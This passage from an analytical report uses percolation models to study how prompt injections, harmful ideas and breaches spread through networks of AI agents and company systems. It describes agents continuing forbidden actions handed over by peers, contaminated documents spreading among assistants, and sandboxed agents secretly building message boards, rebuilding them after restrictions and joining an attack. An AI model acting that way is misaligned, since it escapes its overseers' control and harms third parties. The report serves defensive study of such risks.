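Errors spread because agents reuse each other's work, but some researchers have also tested text that gets an agent to pass it on deliberately. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent devoted to an idea into a coding team with five others and let each run for 30 turns. Some ideas were harmless, such as concern for whales, and others were hostile, such as AI dominance over humans. The researchers counted an agent as affected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

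Adoption was much lower when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest. In the fully connected team, much of the spread had come directly from the first agent. One agent persuading five others directly shows that the crossing probability is high, but not that spread can sustain itself.

A second set-up tested this with agents that met in pairs and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. If a share p of meetings passes the idea on, the idea tends to spread when each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the branching ratio rule again. Some ideas spread for up to ten steps, but their content often changed on the way. In one chain, a demand for AI rights weakened into a general promise to take the next agent seriously. In percolation models, the same thing arrives at every node, so they could predict the spread of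 ideas like these correctly and still overstate the harm.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a setup closer to a permission graph. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants only read and write documents that their users exchange, and never message each other. The researchers ran each of 36 such settings, with 3 to 12 assistants, twice for each of four models. Every run started with one contaminated document.

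| Model | Reads of a contaminated document that affected the assistant | Chance that a chain continued for another step | Assistants affected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The middle column corrects for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended. A chain counts as continuing if it affects at least one more assistant, no matter how many read the document, so the column does not show a crossing probability.

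The first column gives the crossing probability for reading, but to spread the attack, an affected assistant must also write it into its next document. Averaged over the models, the attacker's goal appeared in 69% of the documents that affected assistants wrote, and about half as often with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. If the agents in the company with 50 agents and 1,000 systems run on GPT-5.6 Luna, and only reads can fail, an attack sustains itself from six connectors per agent. If writes can fail too, the combined crossing probability is roughly 24%, and the attack needs ten connectors per agent.

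The rates also depend on how much effort the researchers put into tuning the attack, which they did separately for each model. Tuning took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 for Grok 4.6 because of the cost, when about a fifth of attacks were reaching a second assistant. A company can't treat these rates as fixed properties of the models, since a more patient attacker may raise them.

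### A few assistants do most of the spreading

The researchers then ran each model in three larger settings with 30 assistants and three contaminated documents, for a total of 12 runs. The attack reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. Assistants reached early each spread it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below one as unaffected assistants ran out. None of the averages started below one, so the runs don't show whether an attack would die out in that case.

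In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, spread between assistants was uneven, a pattern epidemiologists call superspreading. The paper reports that 53% of affected assistants affected no others and that the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

Some of that unevenness is due to chance. Every affected assistant apart from the first few caught the attack from another, so the average number of transmissions per affected assistant must be a little below one (here, about 0.9). If transmissions were spread among the affected assistants at random, about 41% would still pass the attack to no others, and the top 20% would cause a little over half of all transmissions. The observed figures are higher, but not dramatically.

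The rest probably comes from the network, because the three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Documents can also spread the attack. One document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run trace back to it. The attack could return if an administrator cleared every assistant's memory but left the document in place.

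Uneven spread also makes a single attack harder to forecast. With a branching ratio of 1.5 and transmissions that vary only by chance, an attack that starts with one assistant dies out 42% of the time. If the number of transmissions follows a geometric distribution, which is more uneven, the attack dies out 67% of the time. A company could see several attacks in a row die out and wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold.

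### Having a path and taking it

Spread from one agent to another requires a path between them and a recipient that acts on what it receives. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined these two conditions separately in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*.

To look for paths between agents, the researchers inspected 14 set-ups that developers use to test agents on separate tasks. In one, each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off part of the computer, but all the containers joined the same network by default. The researchers used one container to read a file served from another. Switching off the receiving container's network closed the path. In a second set-up, each session had its own network, and the same attempt failed. A list of permissions would have shown the agents as separate in both set-ups.

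To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues had agents take over a half-finished task whose next step was a forbidden action, such as changing a record without authority. They ran each of 20 scenarios once per condition. The table shows how often four models carried out the forbidden action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request for the harmful action | Half-finished harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
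| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses a harmful request from a user may therefore still continue the same work when it seems to come from a fellow agent. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. The normal-task figures are less informative, because seeing no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

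Wu and colleagues write the branching ratio as the expected number of handovers times the chance of adoption. If that chance is 40%, an affected agent would need to hand its work to more than 2.5 others on average for spread to sustain itself. If it is 95%, the agent would need to hand its work to just over one. But the researchers never observed a chain. An agent that carries out a forbidden action has not necessarily passed it on, so the 40% and 95% figures are probably too high to use as crossing probabilities.

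### What moves the crossing probability

The experiments measured different things, and their results can't be averaged.

| Experiment | What the agent received | How often it adopted it | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | A neighbour's wrong answer | 33% | The prompt determined it |
| Xie and colleagues | A false notice | 37–92% per round | Fitted to the whole team's curve |
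| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | A contaminated document | 69–100% | Leaves out the writing step |
| Wu and colleagues | A half-finished harmful task | 40–95% | Leaves out passing it on |
| *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* | A post shared by one of three contacts | Up to 23%, but 82% for one post | Comes from one small model |

The choice of model mattered in every experiment that compared several. In the coding teams of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions.

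The wording of a message can also affect whether it spreads. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into a team's messages, it rarely reached the finished work. When they worded the same kind of claim to sound official or urgent, it reached the finished work in 77–100% of cases in five of the six frameworks and in 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a central supervisor, but almost every such attempt succeeded in LangGraph, so two teams with the same shape can have very different crossing probabilities.

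Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones in the coding teams. Wu and colleagues found that it also matters whether the half-finished task includes the forbidden step. When it did, deepseek-v4-flash carried out the step 85% of the time, but it never did so when they cut the task off before that step.

Repetition raises the chance further. If the chance is 37% per round, a neighbour that repeats an error for three rounds has a 75% chance of passing it on. An experiment that stops after one message would give the 37% figure, but for agents that share a chat for a week, the chance is closer to 75% or higher still.

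An agent's instructions also affect how susceptible it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents were more susceptible than agents with a task, and that a short warning in the instructions made agents almost immune. Checking messages helps only if the system acts on the result. A filter that Xie and colleagues built kept the planted claim out of the finished work in 89–94% of runs, depending on how strict it was. A version that detected false claims without blocking them kept it out in only 3% of runs, about the same as no filter.

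The rates vary so much that the choice of rate can determine whether a forecast predicts an outbreak. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents use the model that best resisted prompt injection in a published test. An outbreak in this case requires a success rate above 10%. At the lowest rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the same attack would die out.

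### Agents that need several sources

The percolation formulas assume simple contagion, in which each source has an independent chance of success and one source can be enough. If that chance is 10%, at least one of two sources succeeds 19% of the time. In complex contagion, sources reinforce each other, so two together might succeed 60% of the time even though one alone rarely does.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* directly measures how often mistral:7b, a small open model, shares a political post that accounts it follows have shared. The prompt contained the post, the number of accounts the agent followed and the number of those that had shared it. The researchers asked the agent 200 times for each combination whether it would share the post too. It did so at most 1% of the time when two of ten accounts had shared the post, but between 20% and 94% of the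 time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of those contacts (about 6) had shared, and agents with 152 contacts did so at about 10% (about 15). The threshold was therefore neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of sources, so Watts's model, which uses a fixed fraction, would be wrong for this model too.

The researchers also simulated networks of 1,000 agents, with a separate query to the model for every decision and 100 runs per setting. Most posts failed to spread if few agents shared them at the start. On networks with hubs, a post spread to at least half of the network once 6–15% of the agents had shared it at the start. The tipping point therefore depends on how many agents share the post at the start. A percolation formula uses only the chance that a single source succeeds, so it could place such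 a network safely below its threshold regardless of the number of starting agents.

The kind of contagion can depend on the content. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the post about gun rights, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post jumped to 73% of the agents when only 1.6% shared it initially, while the reach of the other posts grew gradually with the number of initial sharers.

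Classical cascade theory predicted all this well, including the tipping points, provided the researchers used the measured response for every number of contacts. Measuring those responses took about two million queries per post. When they used one average response for all agents instead, the predicted cascade size on networks with hubs was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. The predictions were good partly because the agents had no memory and saw only two numbers about their contacts. Deployed agents also see who sent a message and what arguments it contains.

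Simple contagion is probably the better model for prompt injection, because a single contaminated document was usually enough for infection in the experiments with assistants. Complex contagion seems more likely for factual errors that an agent can check against other sources.

A common cause can start a complex contagion by affecting many agents at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents made decisions the researchers had measured in real language models. One fake headline crashed the market in every run because all the agents read it and sold, which is a common-cause failure that needs no spread between agents. But if a faulty update put the same error into a tenth of a company's agents, they could then convince the rest, even though any one of them alone would have convinced nobody.

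### Minorities that overturn a convention

Position also matters in complex contagion. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had agreed on one of two words and a committed minority that always used the other. Each uncommitted agent chose its word based on its last five interactions. The simulations used tables of model responses instead of running a language model, which allowed the researchers to simulate up to 100,000 agents. Four of the researchers had extracted the tables for an earlier study from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all now old models.

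They then used networks of 10,000 agents to look for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the network with the largest hubs, the median size of this minority was 3% if it occupied the hubs, 16% if it was placed at random and 35% if it occupied the nodes with the fewest links. On a network with links spread more evenly, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, in the same order.

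More links often made the population harder to overturn, the opposite of what simple contagion would predict. For Phi-4, a randomly placed minority had to make up 13% of the agents to displace the preferred word when each agent had four links, and 29% when every agent could interact with every other. For Llama, the required share fell from 31% with four links to 24% with all agents connected. Depending on the model, a company that removed connectors to limit prompt injection could therefore make its agents easier for a stubborn minority to sway.

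### From messages to permissions

Researchers chose the networks in all these experiments, and no network was copied from a company's permission graph. Most of the links carry messages or posts, and sharing a post is much simpler than reading a customer database and writing to a file store. The networks of assistants that exchange documents are the most similar to a permission graph, because a document that one assistant can edit and another can read connects them in the same way as a shared system. But their users and tasks were simulated, and the largest of these networks had 30 assistants.

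To test the percolation formula directly, researchers would copy a real permission graph into a test environment. They would measure the crossing probability for one model and one kind of message, calculate the number of connectors at which the branching ratio passes one, and publish that forecast before adding any connectors. They would then add connectors step by step and release the same attack many times at each step. With 50 agents, spread would increase gradually even if the formula were right, so they would need enough runs to distinguish a rise around the forecast point from one that follows the number of connectors.

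## Breaches, worms and outages in connected systems

Until somebody runs such a test, reports on breaches and outages are the best evidence of how attacks and failures spread through companies' real systems. A percolation threshold is relevant only if affected systems keep affecting others. Many large incidents look more like a star, where one service directly affects hundreds of others, or a chain, where an attacker moves from one system to the next until reaching something valuable.

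### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, offered connectors from Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. A company that turned on the Salesforce connector gave Drift a token, a credential that let it into the company's Salesforce account without a password.

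Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to export data from these accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The theft affected more than 700 customers, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*. A statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* says the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. In the permission graph, this was a short path to a hub linked to every affected customer.

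From that point, the damage to one customer didn't depend on the damage to any other. If each of 700 tokens has a 10% chance of working, about 70 customers lose data; at 20%, about 140 do. The damage grows in proportion to the crossing probability, with no threshold.

The percolation formulas give misleading answers for a star-shaped network. With one service and 700 customers, the mean excess degree is 349.5, which puts the threshold at 0.3% and suggests that almost any attack would sustain itself. But an attack that starts at the centre cannot spread any further after the first step. If the arrows run only from Drift to its customers, the directed formula gives the opposite answer, that no giant component can form even if every link works. Neither result shows that a single theft could expose hundreds of companies.

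A simple count of connections would have been more useful, but only to Salesforce or Salesloft. Salesforce could have listed the outside applications that held tokens for the most customers and checked those first. A customer couldn't do this, because its permission graph would show only its own connector to Drift.

By computing exact reach, each customer could have found the most it could lose directly. Google first advised that the theft affected only connections to Salesforce. Two days later, after finding that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens, it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. A company with a complete graph could have listed all of those tokens on the first day. The attacker's access also stayed within the limits such a graph would have shown. Larsen and colleagues report that the email tokens opened only the Google accounts that someone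 had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

### From one vendor to the next

The attack could have continued beyond Drift's customers. Larsen and colleagues believe that the attacker mainly wanted credentials and searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text of its support cases. Customers may paste such tokens there when asking for help. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

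Cloudflare also recorded one failed attempt at a further step. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tried a token that belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was no longer valid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. It could have been in data stolen from another company that used Drift.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) maps the whole breach as a path from GitHub through the cloud and Salesforce to any secrets in the customer records. SpecterOps, which sells software for drawing such graphs, drew this one after the breach and filled some gaps with speculation. Drawing it beforehand would have required knowing which secrets people had left in which records.

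The Drift theft may have exposed hundreds more Salesforce accounts through one Drift customer, Gainsight. Gainsight makes software for managing customer relationships and had its own connector to Salesforce. In autumn 2025, attackers used that connector to reach Gainsight's customers. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. According to Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch*, the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed that it used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight, and then got into about 285 more Salesforce accounts. When CyberScoop published its report, Gainsight had not explained how the attackers got its tokens.

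If the claim is true, the attack spread from about 700 companies to another 285, an average of 0.4 each. Because that average is below one, the attack as a whole was dying out. It reached all 285 through one vendor, and three such vendors among the 700 would have raised the average to 1.2. Whether this kind of theft can keep spreading may therefore depend on a few vendors that connect to many customers.

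Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but that did not invalidate passwords already copied from the stolen records. Gainsight's breach began about two months later. A graph of the links that existed in October would have omitted Drift's connection to Salesforce, even though the effects of the Drift theft could still spread.

### Klue's abandoned connector

A similar theft occurred in June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about business competitors and connects to its customers' sales tools, including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub credential on 11 June to add code to the service that runs its connectors. The code collected customers' tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected service that morning. The security firm CrowdStrike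 found no sign that the attacker had entered any other part of Klue's systems.

Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company whose data the attacker stole, traced the breach to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype connector and then abandoned. Huntress and Klue describe the credential differently, so it isn't clear whether they mean the same one. If Huntress is right, the link that let the attacker in would have been missing from a graph of the connectors Klue was using, but not from a list of valid credentials.

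The number of victims is uncertain. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed an impact, several of them security companies. BetaKit noted that Klue had not revealed how many of its clients the breach affected. Klue has fewer known victims than Drift, but it did not necessarily have fewer connections, because the attacker had about a day instead of ten and companies that stay silent aren't counted.

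### A chain through one employee's AI tool

Vercel (2026), which hosts web applications, describes a breach that took a longer route. An attacker first broke into Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one Vercel employee used, and then took these steps:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account.
2. That account opened the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the attacker entered one of Vercel's internal environments.
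4. In that environment, the attacker read stored settings for some customers' projects. These can include passwords and keys, although the attacker could read only the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive.

If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 6% of the time. Adding connectors elsewhere in the company would not have changed that chance unless they created another route. A percolation threshold would therefore not have helped, and neither would a hub count, because an employee with one extra AI tool has barely more connections than other employees. Calculating exact reach would have revealed the route if Vercel's graph had included tools that employees had connected themselves.

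Context.ai was also the centre of a star. Vercel believes the attack on Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, but its bulletin describes only the route into Vercel. The same attack could therefore look like a star to Context.ai and a chain to Vercel.

Vercel also publishes software packages that other developers build into their programs. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the attacker had not altered any of them. If the attacker had, every developer who installed an altered package might have been at risk.

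### A worm in software packages

Packages can also carry an attack that spreads by itself. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing to npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages, where it could infect the next person to install them.

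The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Because each new infection had to pass through the registry, this block lowered the crossing probability of every link at once. But a modified version infected hundreds more packages in November.

A branching ratio is the right quantity here, but the number of infected packages is a poor guide to it, because the worm spread from one developer's account to another and a single account could control many packages. If the affected developers had ten packages each, 500 infected packages would represent only 50 accounts.

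The branching ratio also depends on how long infected packages stay online. Suppose an affected developer has ten packages, two other package developers install each one every day, and one installation in ten gives the worm a usable credential. The worm then spreads from that developer to two others per day. If the registry removes the packages in less than 12 hours, the ratio falls below one and the worm dies out. Anyone calculating the threshold the day before the outbreak would have needed to estimate this response time, as well as the number of developers with publishing credentials on their computers.

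Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues had measured some of the links years earlier. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. An attacker who controlled a very small number of maintainers' accounts could have put malicious code into most packages. This calculation of exact reach correctly identified maintainers' accounts as the weak point, but it did not show which computers held credentials, so it could not have predicted the worm's route.

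### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software over the Internet. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at its data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted 142 services, by PPC Land's count. The count alone doesn't distinguish common-cause failures from failures that spread, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives enough detail to do so.

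| Time (Pacific) | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm – 2:40 am | Connections to DynamoDB, a database service | An automated system had deleted the service's Internet address |
| 2:25 – 5:28 am | Launches of new servers | The system that manages servers could not clear its backlog |
| 6:21 – 10:36 am | Network connections for new servers | The delayed launches had created a second backlog |
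| 5:30 am – 2:09 pm | Some load balancers, which divide traffic among servers | Health checks failed on new servers and took working equipment out of use |

The first stage was a common-cause failure. DynamoDB's address disappeared because two copies of a program that updates addresses interfered with each other. AWS's customers and many of its own services lost access to the database at the same time. AWS ran three copies of the program in separate locations so that one could take over from another, but this did not protect against a flaw in how they worked together.

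The later stages of the outage meet Russo's test for failure propagation, because new problems arose after the original fault was gone. AWS had restored the address by 2:25 am, but the disruption continued until 2:20 pm. DynamoDB itself was unavailable for only about a fifth of the total time.

The backlog in the second stage came from a routine check that depends on DynamoDB. Every few minutes, AWS's management system renews a record, called a lease, for each physical server. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many to renew that its attempts timed out and it put them back in the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

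A simplified example shows how abrupt such a collapse can be. Suppose the system can renew 100 leases a minute, works on all waiting leases at once and abandons any attempt that takes longer than ten minutes. It can renew 1,000 waiting leases just in time, but with 1,100 every renewal would take eleven minutes, so all of them fail and return to the queue. Failed attempts use up the capacity that successful ones need, the extra feedback that ordinary retries lack. Engineers ended the real collapse by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, which emptied the queues.

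This collapse has a threshold, but it is a number of waiting tasks, which nobody could calculate by counting links. A hub count would have shown that many services relied on DynamoDB, but it would not have predicted the eleven hours of trouble after DynamoDB recovered. Exact reach would have overpredicted the damage to servers that were already running. They stayed healthy throughout because they needed DynamoDB only for changes such as starting or stopping. To show this difference, a dependency graph would need separate arrows for running a server and launching one.

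The graph would also have needed links that few customers could have known about. For about an hour and a half, some users worldwide could not log in to Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Before the recovery could go further, AWS's engineers also had to restore some internal tools that depended on the service they were repairing.

The outage also hit AI services that a company might use as backups for each other. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Perplexity among the services that users lost access to.

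### A message board that agents made themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the shared package cache that Russo describes. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

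The graph that OpenAI intended had no links between agents. Any threshold calculated from that graph the day before, or a count of its links between agents, would have wrongly implied that nothing could spread between them, whatever the crossing probability.

A more careful calculation of reach might have revealed the route the first time agents used it. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving notes for each other in the cache in May. They used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to fetch software packages, which also let them write to the cache. A graph based on what the credentials allowed would have had arrows in both directions between every agent and the cache, and searching it would have shown that every agent could affect every other. OpenAI seems to have considered what the credentials were for, and so did not expect this use.

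By July, even that graph would have been wrong. Early that month, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work and restricted what agents could do with the cache. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents soon started a new message board in a different form. An up-to-date list of permissions would therefore have shown fewer links than the agents could use.

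Records of the links in use were a better source. An internal team at OpenAI noticed activity on the message board in May. In late June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents that were using the cache in this way. On 4 July, the agents used the cache so heavily that it became unavailable. Incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages were. Comparing the records with the intended graph would have shown, without any formula, that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging information, but somebody had to make that comparison and act on the difference.

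More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of the first message, and many more joined later. This growth resembles an epidemic, but it didn't depend only on agents recruiting one another. OpenAI had started new groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, which added to the number that could find the board, and agents often came across it on their own while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks.

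The attack on Hugging Face did spread through the board. Of the 533 agents active there during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. If every agent could read every message, the branching ratio would reach one when each message had only a 0.2% chance of persuading each reader. The observed rate of joining was hundreds of times as high, although agents read many messages and those on the board had already chosen to cooperate. The board took the system from a state where spread was impossible to one far above the threshold, without a gradual increase in connections that OpenAI could have monitored.

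Most agents never used the board. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, the 1,200 that used it were 6% of the total. Wijk and colleagues focused on agents that used the board, so the 90% figure doesn't show how other agents would have responded to it.

### Attacks that get no case report

Every event described so far was large enough for somebody to investigate it and publish the findings. Attacks that fail at the first step are rarely written up, so these events may make connections look more dangerous than they are on average. Okta, a company that manages logins, published an exception. Its *The Salesloft incident* explains that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved Internet addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* adds that the company also used Gainsight and escaped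 that breach.

According to CyberScoop, the attacker targeted more than 700 Drift customers, including Okta, which had protection that the security company Zscaler lacked. There were therefore fewer successful thefts than targets, but the difference is unknown. A permission graph would have shown the same arrow from Drift to both companies, even though the attack could succeed only against Zscaler.

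A very rough estimate of the crossing probability for Gainsight is a fifth, because Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts and Gainsight had about 1,000 customers. However, some customers may have several accounts, and the attackers may not have tried them all.

Reading only about large events can also make a system below its threshold seem above it. Suppose the branching ratio is 0.8 and transmissions vary only by chance. About 45% of attacks then stop at the first system, while 12% affect ten or more before dying out. Someone who heard only about the 12% might conclude that attacks usually sustain themselves.

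Knowing the final number of victims doesn't correct this mistake, because once a large attack has ended, the average number of transmissions per affected system is just below one, whether one hub caused them all or the attack passed along a single chain. The same was true of the assistants that exchanged documents. Estimating a branching ratio would require investigators to publish which system affected which, and more companies to report failed attempts, as Okta did.
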